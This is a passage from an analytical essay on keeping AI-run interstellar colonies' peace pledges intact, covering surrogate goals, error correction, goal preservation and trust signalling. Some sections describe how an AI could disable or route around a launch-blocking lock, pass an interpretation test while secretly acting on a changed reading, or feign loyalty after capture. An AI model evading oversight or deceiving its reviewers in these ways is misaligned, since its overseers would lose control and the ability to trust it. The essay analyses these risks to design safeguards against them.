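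The colony may need more than a slight increase in how often it gives in to threats against decoys. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that a threatener may have private reasons to prefer the real target, perhaps because it is easier to reach. In the decoy example, if the colony gave in to 75% of threats against decoys instead of 70%, the neighbour would gain about half a star more per threat by threatening decoys. That would persuade neighbours whose private reasons are worth less than half a star, but the colony would lose an extra half a star per threat on average.

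Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether an AI can treat threats against a surrogate goal like ordinary threats. They gave language-model agents the surrogate goal of preventing others from burning money. In 101 scenarios, they compared the agents' responses to threats to burn money with the same models' usual responses to equally costly threats to harm their users. Describing the goal in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, matched the responses best. In a three-step method that did nearly as well, the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and decides how to respond in a fresh session that contains only the rewritten version.

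The three-step method also changed the agents' other behaviour least. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed their choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that could only give in or refuse. A colony has more options, and might evacuate a threatened habitat. But a decoy has nobody to evacuate, and Oesterheld and colleagues say it is unclear what the matching response would be in such cases.

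A stranger also has to recognize the surrogate. Baumann sees a conflict, because observers learn what an agent values mostly by watching what it does, while a good surrogate should hardly affect the agent's behaviour. A neighbour would see the colony working hard to keep people alive and ignoring platinum spheres, and would conclude that it doesn't care about the spheres. Decoys that dodge the way habitats do are more convincing, but they use up the colony's material and fuel.

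If the colony built fewer decoys than habitats to save material, a neighbour that wanted to make a larger threat would run out of decoys and threaten real habitats. Baumann proposes a surrogate without an upper limit to prevent this. For instance, the colony could count each further weapon fired at the same decoy as the loss of another habitat.

Colonies that share a design can coordinate their surrogate goals more easily. If ten sister colonies all care about anyone's inhabitants, but each cares only about its own decoys, a threat to one habitat puts pressure on all ten, while a threat to a decoy puts pressure on one. The neighbour would then prefer to threaten the habitat. Baumann describes the same difficulty for Alice's relatives, who also don't want her to die, and sees no easy way for separate agents to coordinate their surrogates. The makers of a seed can solve it by having every copy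 care about every other copy's decoys. Rival makers on Earth would have to agree on a common list of decoys, and aliens would not have that list.

The surrogate goal also has to survive copying. A daughter colony that lost it would let neighbours destroy its decoys rather than make concessions. Neighbours who noticed might go back to threatening habitats, including those of sister colonies.

### Objections and replies

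Threateners may ignore the surrogate because they don't believe in it. Baumann replies that the colony is then no worse off than it would be without the surrogate, because it still cares about its people and responds to threats against them as before. That is right, apart from the material spent on decoys, as long as the makers haven't also made the colony less willing to give in to real threats. Decoys won't help against a neighbour that wants the inhabitants dead, because it isn't bargaining.

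A more serious worry is that the surrogate may attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Baumann mentions that a blackmailer might prefer threatening to make the sphere because death threats are illegal. Between colonies, witnesses could have the same effect as the law. Suppose that the neighbour would lose the equivalent of 40 stars on average if it killed a million people, because other colonies would turn against it, and that using a weapon takes the equivalent of one star. With the earlier chances, a threat against a habitat is worth 7 − 0.24 × 41, or about −2.8 stars, so the neighbour doesn't make it. A threat against a decoy is worth 7 − 0.24 × 1, or about 6.8 stars, so the neighbour does make it. The decoys save nobody, because the neighbour wouldn't have threatened the habitat, and the colony now loses seven stars on average each time.

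This change is not a safe Pareto improvement, because carrying out the two threats would not harm the threatener equally. Baumann recommends a surrogate whose vulnerability changes with circumstances as the real target's does. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) began to model the problem by including harms to the threatener such as lost reputation and the reactions of third parties. Sister colonies could reduce the problem by punishing the destruction of a decoy as severely as the destruction of a habitat. If threateners are deterred mainly by how strangers would react, decoys are probably a mistake.

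Agents may also reason their way out of a surrogate goal. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, argued that such a goal would not last. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect them that she once had to protect her life, so she might invent another surrogate or delete the goal. Baumann replies that she could come to care about keeping her new goals. However, a ban on all changes to her goals would also block improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

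He thinks the problem disappears for an updateless agent, which takes threats to spheres seriously because that is the best policy for staying alive, and never has to change what it values. But a seed that used this solution would rely on the disputed decision theory that a fixed pledge was supposed to make unnecessary.

The three-step method suggests another safeguard, in which the part of the colony's AI that decides whether to give in never learns which hulls are empty. That is easy to arrange for a language model answering one question, but it would be much harder in a mind that runs a whole star system and can observe the hulls itself. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes planned tests for models that behave or reason in ways that would undermine safe Pareto improvements.

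A colony could instead refuse to give in to any threat, which gives a well-informed neighbour no reason to make one. But a neighbour that committed to a threat before learning of this policy may carry it out anyway. Baumann also warns that threateners lose by the policy and might punish colonies that adopt it, harming those colonies' real goals. Surrogate goals, if they work as intended, leave threateners as well off as before. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later refusing threats is also directed at the surrogate.

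### When only one side adopts it

The desert example works only if both countries take part. If Aliceland alone replaced its army with a leader, Bobbesia could invade, leaving Aliceland with a payoff of −5 and Bobbesia with 5. Each country's instruction must therefore take effect only if the other gives the matching one. Colonies that can't read each other's programs would need some other way to check that the other has done so.

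Sometimes one side can make both better off by changing only its own agent's instructions. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots work on projects with a shared resource. Robot 1 does better by stealing from it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner can order it never to steal, and to rank the projects as it would if it were stealing. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners gain at least 1 point however the robots settle the choice of project. A non-aggression pledge could work the same way between colonies if neighbours that believed it spent less on defence.

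A surrogate goal also needs only one side to adopt it. The neighbour doesn't have to sign anything or change its own goals, but it must know about the decoys, believe that the colony cares about them, and find them at least as good a target as the habitats. A colony whose neighbours have pledged nothing could therefore protect its people from carried-out threats, though they could still extort its stars from it. If both sides had decoys, threats carried out by either would hit empty hulls, but if a colony has pledged never to threaten anyone, its neighbour doesn't need decoys against it.

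## Keeping the pledge intact through copying and self-modification

Decoys, border rules and a ban on attacks work only while the colony still has them. A colony could lose its pledge through a copying error. Its AI could rewrite its own goals, or keep the pledge's wording but interpret it differently. Somebody could also capture the seed and replace the pledge.

Scientists first worried about copying errors. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that no cautious civilization would build self-copying probes, because a mutation might turn the probes against their makers or remove the limits on their growth. As *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) recounts, Tipler conceded the danger but replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can deliberately design machines to restrict faulty copying.

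### Errors in the data

A simple calculation supports Tipler on stored data. A pledge with a gigabyte of definitions and worked cases has 8 billion bits. If each bit has a one-in-100-billion chance of flipping on any given day, roughly the rate in ordinary computer memory, a single copy would pick up an error about every 12 days. The simplest remedy is to store every bit several times, compare the copies once a day, and reset any that disagree with the majority. An error lasts only if most copies of the same bit flip on the same day.

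| Copies of each bit | Wrong bits expected in one colony after a billion years | Wrong bits expected across 100 billion colonies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About half of them | About half of them |
| 3 | 0.9 | 88 billion |
| 5 | 0.00000000003 | 3 |
| 7 | Almost none | 0.0000000001 |

Seven gigabytes would still add almost nothing to a seed's mass. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, point out that simple repetition is wasteful, and that spacecraft use more efficient codes, which add a few extra bits calculated from the data. Nesting one such code inside another makes the error rate fall exponentially while the resources used for correction grow only linearly.

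Accidents can also destroy whole stores of data. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) worked out how many backups would be enough. Suppose each backup has a 10% chance per century of being lost, and the colony replaces lost ones before the next century. With ten backups in separate places, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is one in 10 billion. Over a billion years, that adds up to a 0.1% chance.

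With any fixed number of backups, the colony will eventually lose the data, because even a tiny risk of losing every copy accumulates over time. But the number of backups needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. In this example, adding slightly more than one backup each time the colony's age grows tenfold gives it some chance of keeping the data indefinitely.

These results assume that backups fail independently, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks shared by all the backups to eventually be the main threat. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying every backup at once would almost certainly do so within a billion years, however many backups the colony had. The repair system is one such shared risk, since a fault in it could overwrite good backups with bad ones. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent repair systems that check and replace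 one another.

### Errors in the machinery

A colony also has to build the machines that read the blueprint. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that these machines could get worse with each copy even if no bit in the computer ever changed. Living cells face the same danger because ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, themselves contain proteins. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, a failure called an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above a critical accuracy, where errors settle at a stable level.

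In Kowald's model, each probe keeps 95% of its parent's function, and copying slows down as function declines. Copying stops when function falls to 10%, after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100.

A seed that makes long jumps would do much better. Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic plan needs at most three generations, which would leave 86% of the original function. A frontier that spreads through 250 generations could lose at most 0.9% in each, and one that takes 25 million short jumps could lose only about one part in 11 million per jump.

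*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) claims that error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations eliminate this problem. A generation limit would stop the decline from going too far, but error-correcting codes can't repair a badly made gear. Freitas and Merkle describe a robot arm whose flaw reappears in every arm it builds, even though the blueprint is unchanged. A colony could avoid this by checking its tools against a standard it did not inherit. For example, atoms of a given element emit the same wavelengths of light at every star, so a colony could use those wavelengths to recalibrate its measurements of length.

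Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe. He thinks nobody would bother, because higher accuracy makes copying slower, and builders who live a few thousand years at most want quick results from nearby stars. That reasoning doesn't seem to fit makers who send seeds to other galaxies, and an AI might have no natural lifespan. Makers who want a pledge to last also have another reason to want accurate copying, since errors could alter the pledge.

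Most of Kowald's failing probes would stop working rather than turn hostile. But a probe could lose the ability to keep its pledge before it loses the ability to copy itself. After ten generations in his model, a probe has 60% of its original function and still builds copies, but its instruments might no longer detect microbes on a moon it is about to dismantle. A probe should therefore test its instruments at every stop and build no copies if they fail.

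Limits on copying can fail too. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, compares them to telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides until it can no longer divide. Cancer cells escape this limit, usually by making an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. A colony whose copy counter broke would likewise leave more descendants than colonies with working counters. Ellery and Eiben also designed kill switches for a self-copying lunar factory by making it depend on salt from Earth and metals from a central mine. But Ellery notes that only error correction would carry over to an interstellar probe.

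Another safeguard is to make the design fragile. Freitas and Merkle note that von Neumann's self-copying machine could survive some mutations because he wanted to know how machines might evolve. Makers of a pledge want to prevent such evolution, and Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design a replicator in which every mutation leads to a breakdown. For example, they could encrypt the pledge together with the factory's blueprints, so that damage to either leaves the colony unable to build seeds.

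### One failure among 100 billion colonies

A pledge holds only if every colony keeps it, whereas Sandberg and Armstrong's backups need only one surviving copy. If each of *N* colonies has an independent chance *p* of losing the pledge, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 1 − e<sup>−*Np*</sup> for small *p*. If every star in the galaxy had a colony, *N* would be about 100 billion.

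| Chance that a given colony loses the pledge | Chance that at least one of 100 billion does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 billion | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 billion | 63% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The figure *p* has to include every cause of failure, and the chance that somebody captures a seed or that its AI misreads the pledge is surely much higher than one in a trillion. Makers should therefore expect some colonies to fail and plan for neighbouring colonies to be able to contain them.

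The table assumes that colonies fail independently. If they share a design flaw, the chance that at least one fails may be lower, but they could all fail together. Errors also pass to descendants. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the first colony in a galaxy sends seeds to nearly every star in it, so a fault there could reach all 100 billion. That colony needs the most careful checks, including a comparison with the sister seed that landed in the same galaxy.

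A small fault could do a lot of damage if the pledge protects only the colony's own kind. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers probes that use other probes for material after a mutation in their self-recognition. If the same code handles recognition and the search for resources, one error could affect both, and the mutants could outcompete the original probes. A pledge that protects all inhabited places, whoever built them, does not depend on recognizing relatives.

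### Deliberate changes to its goals

Error correction can't stop a colony from changing its pledge on purpose, but an AI normally has a reason to keep its goals. For example, a colony that wants never to attack anyone would reject a change that made it want its neighbour's stars more than peace. It would judge the change by its current goals and predict that its changed self would attack. An AI can also directly want to keep a goal, as in Forethought's example of someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep wanting to.

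If the makers write a goal that covers only the colony's own actions, the colony could build a successor without the pledge and let it attack. The sample clause prevents this by forbidding the colony to build or arm anyone else for an attack. If the goal is instead to keep the total number of attacks low, the colony would attack one neighbour whenever it expected that to prevent two other attacks. The colony should therefore refuse to attack or to build anything that will attack, whatever the attack might prevent.

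The makers could instead impose the pledge as an external restriction, for example with a device that blocks any launch towards an inhabited system. An AI that wants that system's stars might disable the device, build a launcher elsewhere, or persuade somebody else to attack. If it has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of finding a way around the device, it has an even chance of succeeding within about 7,000 years. If the AI holds the pledge as a goal, nobody inside the colony is trying to get around it.

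Engineers can inspect a simple lock that blocks attacks much more easily than they can verify that training gave an AI the goal they intended. Using both the lock and the trained goal is safer than using either alone. An AI that wants to avoid attacking will keep the lock working, and the lock might stop an attack if the AI's goal turns out to be slightly wrong.

Learning makes the pledge harder to protect. Ellery and Eiben would prevent learning by fixing the connection strengths in their machine's neural network, but they admit that circuits made from local materials would vary and need some adjustment. A colony that runs a star system for thousands of years must learn much more than that. Its pledge may also be stored across the same network as its other knowledge, in which case its makers couldn't lock the pledge and leave the rest free to change.

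### An AI that checks its successors

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed a way to preserve AIs' goals as they learn and change. As Forethought summarizes their argument, a government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies of the AI in several places. The government would later reload the original to check that the working AIs still had their original goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution.

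A seed could carry a frozen copy of its AI from launch day and wake it to review every successor and every new kind of weapon. But after 10,000 years, the frozen AI might not understand the colony's designs, and it would see only what the colony showed it. So it should have its own telescopes and control over launches, and it should answer simple questions, such as whether a craft is on course for an inhabited star. The colony's AI could also replace the reviewer, so the scheme is safest if that AI wants the review to continue.

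A colony can improve its safeguards after launch, so they don't have to be good enough for a billion years from the start. Forethought describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses them to make itself secure for twenty, then forty, and so on. Terms that start at ten years and keep doubling add up to a billion years after about 27 terms. If each term carries a 1% risk of losing the pledge, the total risk is 24%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each term, the total stays below 2%. A young colony should therefore improve its safeguards before it redesigns its own mind.

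### Trusting a successor as capable as itself

An AI that wants to pass on a goal may not be able to tell whether a successor has it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 using tiling agents, which approve building agents like themselves, much as tiles repeat in a pattern.

An AI that acts only when it can prove the action is safe might want to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. The successor will face situations the AI can't foresee, so the AI can't check each of the successor's future actions. Instead, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

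Löb's theorem, which also lets programs cooperate by proving things about each other, then limits what the AI can prove. If the AI could prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" for every P, it could prove everything, including that an unsafe action is safe. A sound proof system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

The AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system, and so on. An AI that starts with a series of 100 progressively weaker systems, each able to verify the next, runs out of systems after 100 redesigns.

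Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved, and they left open how an AI that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Real AI systems don't prove their actions safe, so the theorem doesn't rule out colonies building trustworthy successors. But it shows that an AI's confidence in its own reasoning is not proof that its successor will be safe. Until somebody solves this, a colony should send out exact copies of the design its makers tested, and limit redesign to parts that don't control weapons or launches.

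### Keeping the words but changing their meaning

A colony could preserve its pledge exactly and still attack someone. The sample clause protects "living or thinking beings". A colony might meet a civilization of software minds, decide that software doesn't think, and take apart the computers they run on. It might also conclude that destroying a neighbour does no damage if it stores a perfect record of it. These conclusions would be most tempting when the colony wants the neighbour's material.

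Worked cases fix the pledge's meaning more precisely than definitions do. The makers could store several thousand cases with the correct answers and require the colony to judge a random sample before each launch. If a new reading of the pledge changes 1% of the answers, a sample of 500 cases has a 99.3% chance of exposing it. The check is weaker if the colony recognizes the test, since it could give the old answers and then act on its new reading. The check also misses a new reading that changes answers only in situations the cases don't cover.

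The colony could send unclear cases to the frozen original, which would still interpret the pledge as it did at launch. If the original has never encountered anything like the beings involved, the pledge should protect them, so that a mistake would lose the colony some material rather than destroy a civilization.

### A captured seed

Anyone who captures a seed can change its pledge without persuading it. A craft flying at half the speed of light is hard to catch, but it has to brake at its destination, where its exhaust is visible and a rival may already be waiting. The rival could disable the self-destruct system, copy the AI, and give it new goals while leaving its memories and passwords unchanged.

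The captured seed would then settle, grow and send the expected reports to its sister colonies. It could answer questions about the pledge correctly, since it still has the text, and prove its identity with its real keys. Decades or millennia later, after the other colonies had begun to accept its software or let its craft dock, it could attack them all at once. Its good behaviour until then would not be evidence of loyalty, since a loyal colony would have behaved the same way.

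Colonies can limit the damage by not giving seeds passwords to their parents' systems and by treating messages from daughter colonies like messages from strangers. They would then have to give up most exchanges of software, which the sample clause would allow between willing colonies. Ellery and Eiben go further and would let their self-copying machines receive messages but not send any to each other. That rule would prevent colonies from infecting one another, but it would also keep them from warning each other about a colony that breaks the pledge.

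### Amending the pledge without repealing it

An unchangeable pledge protects against all these losses except capture and reinterpretation, but it also preserves the makers' mistakes. The sample clause treats every planet and moon as inhabited until a search finds no life. If microbes lived deep inside nearly all of them, a colony might have to build from asteroids alone. In our Solar System, the asteroids together have less than 1% of Mercury's mass. Protecting too little is a worse mistake. If the makers' definition of thinking left out a kind of mind they had never imagined, the pledge would never protect it.

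The colony could be allowed to add protections to the pledge but not remove them. It could then correct a pledge that protects too little, but not one that protects too much. A hostile neighbour could also persuade the colony to protect more and more things until it could no longer defend itself, so no amendment should be able to remove the colony's right to destroy a weapon in flight.

To loosen a rule, such as the one about microbes, a colony could need the consent of seven out of ten sister colonies. If each has a 1% chance of having been captured by a rival, the chance that seven have is about one in a trillion. If each has a 90% chance of surviving to answer, there is a 98.7% chance that at least seven can vote. With all ten within 100 light years, a vote would take at most about 200 years. But the colonies run copies of the same AI, so an argument that fools one may fool them all. The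 frozen original should also have to agree, although it is also a copy and could share the same weakness.

Amendments could also repeal the pledge in small steps. If each one may allow 1% more than the version before it, 70 amendments could double what the colony may do. The reviewers should therefore compare every proposal with the original text. The amendment rule must also be permanent, or a colony could reduce the required votes from seven to one and then repeal the rest by itself.

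The makers might want to keep a key that lets them amend the pledge from home. But whoever holds that key in 50,000 years might share none of their aims, and anyone who stole it could turn every colony that accepts it into a weapon. Losing the key would be much less dangerous if it could only be used to add protections.

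## Convincing rivals who cannot inspect the code

Even a pledge that survives every round of copying reassures a neighbour only if the neighbour believes it. The colony could announce its pledge, but an aggressor that wanted its neighbours to relax would send the same message. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), which weighs the risks of sending messages to aliens, imagines humans finding a weaker species on a rich planet nearby. Our leaders would talk of peace and many of us would mean it, but judging by our history, we would probably take the planet anyway.

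Announcing the pledge also reveals where the colony is. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) repeats the game-theoretic advice that a civilization does best to stay undetected. Accepting the risk of exposure does not reliably show good faith, because a strong aggressor could broadcast the same pledge more safely than a weaker, peaceful colony could.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled states that can respond to a threat by arming or striking first, as well as by backing down, and found that even statements that take no resources to make can change beliefs about intentions. This probably applies more to threats than to promises. A threat provokes the neighbour to arm, so a colony has reason not to make one idly, whereas a false promise of peace carries no such risk.

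### What separates a peaceful sender from an aggressor

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can recognize good workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for the education, so they go without it and take 1. More productive workers keep 1.25, so they buy it. Education therefore identifies the more productive workers even if it teaches nothing, because it costs them less.

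Suppose a colony gains 10 units from a neighbour's trust, and that for each star it leaves empty, a peaceful colony loses 0.5 and an aggressor loses 1, because the aggressor also gives up a base. A peaceful colony would leave up to 20 stars empty to gain that trust and an aggressor only up to 10, so a neighbour that sees 15 left empty can infer that the colony is peaceful.

Spence's two groups earn the same wage from the same certificate, but an aggressor can gain more from trust than a peaceful colony does, because it can attack a neighbour that has lowered its guard. If trust is worth 30 to the aggressor, it will leave more stars empty than any peaceful colony would. A signal can separate the two only if

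*c*<sub>a</sub> / *c*<sub>p</sub> > *T*<sub>a</sub> / *T*<sub>p</sub>,

where *c* is the cost of each unit of the signal and *T* is the value of trust, for an aggressor (a) and a peaceful colony (p). In this case the signal costs the aggressor twice as much, but trust is worth three times as much to it.

### How much a signal should change a neighbour's mind

A signal that some aggressors can fake is still evidence of peaceful intent. Suppose that 10% of expanding civilizations are aggressors, that every peaceful one sends the signal, and that half of the aggressors can fake it and do so. Out of 1,000 civilizations, 900 peaceful and 50 aggressive ones send it, so a sender has a 50/950, or 5.3%, chance of being an aggressor. If only 1% of aggressors can fake the signal, the chance is 1/901, or 0.1%.

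| Share of aggressors at the start | Half of them can afford the signal | 10% can | 1% can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Whether this is enough depends on how reliably the neighbour's strikes work. By Ou's formula, if every aggressor would attack, a 5.3% chance of facing one is just enough to justify a strike that takes no resources to launch and works 95% of the time. If the neighbour's strikes work 99.5% of the time, the signal must be one that hardly any aggressor can send.

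Silence is also evidence of a civilization's intentions. If every peaceful civilization sent the signal, rivals would conclude that a silent one was an aggressor, which is dangerous for strangers who have never heard of the convention. If 10% of civilizations are aggressors, and only half of the peaceful ones and 1% of the aggressors send the signal, silence raises the chance of facing an aggressor from 10% to 18%.

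Signals also go out of date. If a colony has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of losing its pledge, there is a 1% chance that the pledge is gone by the time a rival 1,000 light years away receives its signal. That is ten times the 0.1% doubt that remained after the best signal in the example.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

States have the same difficulty making others believe their threats and commitments. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that they tie their own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs. A leader sinks costs by paying up front, for example by mobilizing troops, and ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if he fails to follow through, such as the anger of voters. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either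 signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) argues, however, that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since it also raises the chance of winning, and that bluffing then becomes possible.

Wasting resources to show sincerity is a poor way to back a peace pledge. A colony that burned a comet's worth of fuel for show would prove that it valued being trusted, but an aggressor may value that even more. A penalty for breaking the pledge works better because it harms only a colony that breaks it. A colony has no voters to impose that penalty, so either its sister colonies must be ready to punish it or the neighbour must hold something the colony would hate to lose.

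Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more kinds of cost. A sender bears installment costs over time, whatever happens. It incurs reducible costs at once but recovers them if it keeps its word. Leaving a star empty is an installment cost, since the colony gives up the star's output every year. Doing so for ten thousand years proves that the colony has borne the cost so far, but it could still settle the star at any time. A deposit of fuel that the neighbour returns after a thousand years of peace would be a reducible cost, though the colony must trust the neighbour to return it.

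Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This favours deposits, a form of reducible cost, but the respondents were judging threats between imaginary countries, not promises of peace.

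### Building trust in small steps

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how states that want peace can convince each other that they do. His *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts at the end of the Cold War, finds that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes his model as a game in two rounds with different stakes. In this version, a peaceful player gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 for exploiting a cooperative partner, 0 if both are hostile, and −1 if its partner exploits it. An aggressor gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 for exploiting a cooperative partner, and its other payoffs are the same. The first round reveals which players are peaceful if its stakes are large enough that an aggressor exploits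 its partner immediately, but small enough that a peaceful player will risk cooperating. With these payoffs, if each side thinks the other is peaceful with probability *t*, the first round's stakes must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second's. Once *t* reaches one half, there is no upper limit.

| Chance that the other side is peaceful | First-round stakes that tell the types apart, as a share of the second round's |
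| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% to 2.04% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| One third | 67% to 200% |
| 90% | 180% or more |

Kydd is right that suitable initial stakes exist however little the two sides trust each other. But if strangers see only a 1% chance that the other is trustworthy, the range of suitable stakes is very narrow, and they would have to choose from it without knowing each other's payoffs. If they see a 90% chance, the initial stakes must be nearly twice as large as the final stakes, or aggressors can behave well at first and attack later.

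Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money. Raising the first-round stakes increased peaceful players' share of cooperative moves from under 60% to nearly 85%, as the theory predicts. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a peaceful partner, pairs of peaceful players still ended in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. An AI might reason more consistently than students, but the seed's makers would draw up its first offers with the same human instincts.

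Building trust across interstellar distances is slow. *SETI at FAST in China* (2023), a plan for a Chinese radio telescope, proposes answering a confirmed alien signal with a simple message from a spacecraft far from Earth, then building trust through consistent, cautious communication. It estimates that the first exchange would take tens of years with nearby stars, thousands with star clusters in our galaxy, and millions with other galaxies.

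A colony that retaliates against every hostile act may learn little from its neighbour's good behaviour. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between getting cooperation now and building trust for later. If every attack brings punishment, even an aggressor will keep the peace to avoid it, so peaceful behaviour doesn't show that a neighbour can be trusted.

### Signals that a distant neighbour could see

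*The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026) calculates a message's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities that the receiver detects it, recognizes it as a signal, interprets it, and acts as the sender hoped. If each of the first three is 80%, the pledge gets through only about half the time, and the rival may still not believe it. Behaviour that a telescope can detect needs less interpretation than a message.

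| Signal | Could a neighbour ten light years away see it? | Would an aggressor lose more by it than a peaceful colony? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving nearby stars empty | Yes, if the colony has clearly settled stars farther off | Slightly |
| Keeping a wide buffer zone | Yes | Yes if its weapons are slow, hardly if they are fast |
| Spreading out for defence | Partly | No |
| Long record of restraint | Yes, if its victims would have been visible | Yes, unless it is waiting for a better chance |
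| Giving hostages or deposits | Yes, it holds them | Yes, if it cannot replace them |
| Sharing sensor data | Yes, it receives the data | Yes, if the data are genuine |

An empty star system could hide small, dark weapons that no telescope would find. A buffer zone 20 light years wide gives the neighbour 20 more years of warning against a projectile at half the speed of light, but only 74 more days against one at 99% of light speed.

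Yoder and Haynes list cutting arms, passing up easy chances to expand and investing in defensive technology as ways states might signal peaceful intent. Scattering habitats is a weak signal because it also protects an aggressor from retaliation, and the lasers that guard the habitats can also attack. Keeping industry exposed around the star is a stronger signal because the neighbour can then punish a betrayal, but it also tempts an aggressive neighbour to attack.

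A record of restraint grows more convincing with time if aggressors are impatient. Suppose a neighbour has a 10% chance of being an aggressor, and each aggressor has a 1% chance per century of visibly giving in to temptation. After 10,000 years, 37% of aggressors would still have clean records, and the chance that a well-behaved neighbour is an aggressor would have fallen to 3.9%. After 50,000 years it would be below 0.1%. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) finds that states can reassure each other by keeping up a cooperative story, without any special sacrifice. An aggressor that does so has to hide its preparations for as long as the story lasts.

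Korhonen makes a similar argument about very old civilizations. A hostile one could have planted automated sentinels in most star systems by now, so if a civilization has gone a billion years without doing so, that is some evidence that it is peaceful. But it may behave well only because it fears unseen witnesses. The video maker Isaac Arthur considers that fear reason enough for any civilization to behave, according to RogueAI's forum post *Is Cooperation the Best Strategy for Alien Civs?* (2019). An aggressor with that fear would behave only until it felt sure that nobody was watching.

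Hostages make an attack unprofitable whatever the attacker's character. If a colony would gain 1 by attacking but lose a deposit worth 2, its neighbour does not need to know whether the colony is peaceful. A copy of an AI makes a poor hostage, since its owner can keep a backup. A deposit of scarce material is better, and a neighbour with its own pledge could destroy it but not a living hostage.

One side has to send its deposit first. A summary of a talk by Sandberg, in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, notes that deals are harder when the parties are too far apart to act simultaneously. Each side could split its deposit into a hundred small shipments, so that neither ever risks much. If the sides take turns, each waiting for the other's shipment to arrive before sending its own, the exchange takes 4,000 years at half the speed of light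 over 10 light years.

Shared sensor data would make a surprise attack harder to prepare. The neighbour can check the data against its own telescope observations. If it can independently check 5% of the records, a colony that doctored 100 of them at random would escape notice only 0.6% of the time. However, an aggressor needs to doctor only the few records that show a launch, and even accurate data can travel no faster than light.

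### Why handing over the code is not enough

In a program game, each side can read the program the other is running. A colony could send its neighbour a program, but that would not prove the colony is running it. *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, an online discussion, treats what a machine is running as a physical fact that others must learn by observing the machine. Detailed logs might prove that a certain program is running, but not that no other program is running beside it.

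One contributor suggests that if a neighbour knows how much computing power the other side has, it could demand solutions to puzzles hard enough to use up all the power the agreed program leaves free. Another objects that the other side could pretend its computers were slower than they are. Over 10 light years this would be easy, since a puzzle and its answer take 20 years to make the round trip and a fast machine can delay its reply. If a secret attack program needs a millionth of a colony's computing power, the neighbour's estimate of the total would have to be accurate to one part in a million.

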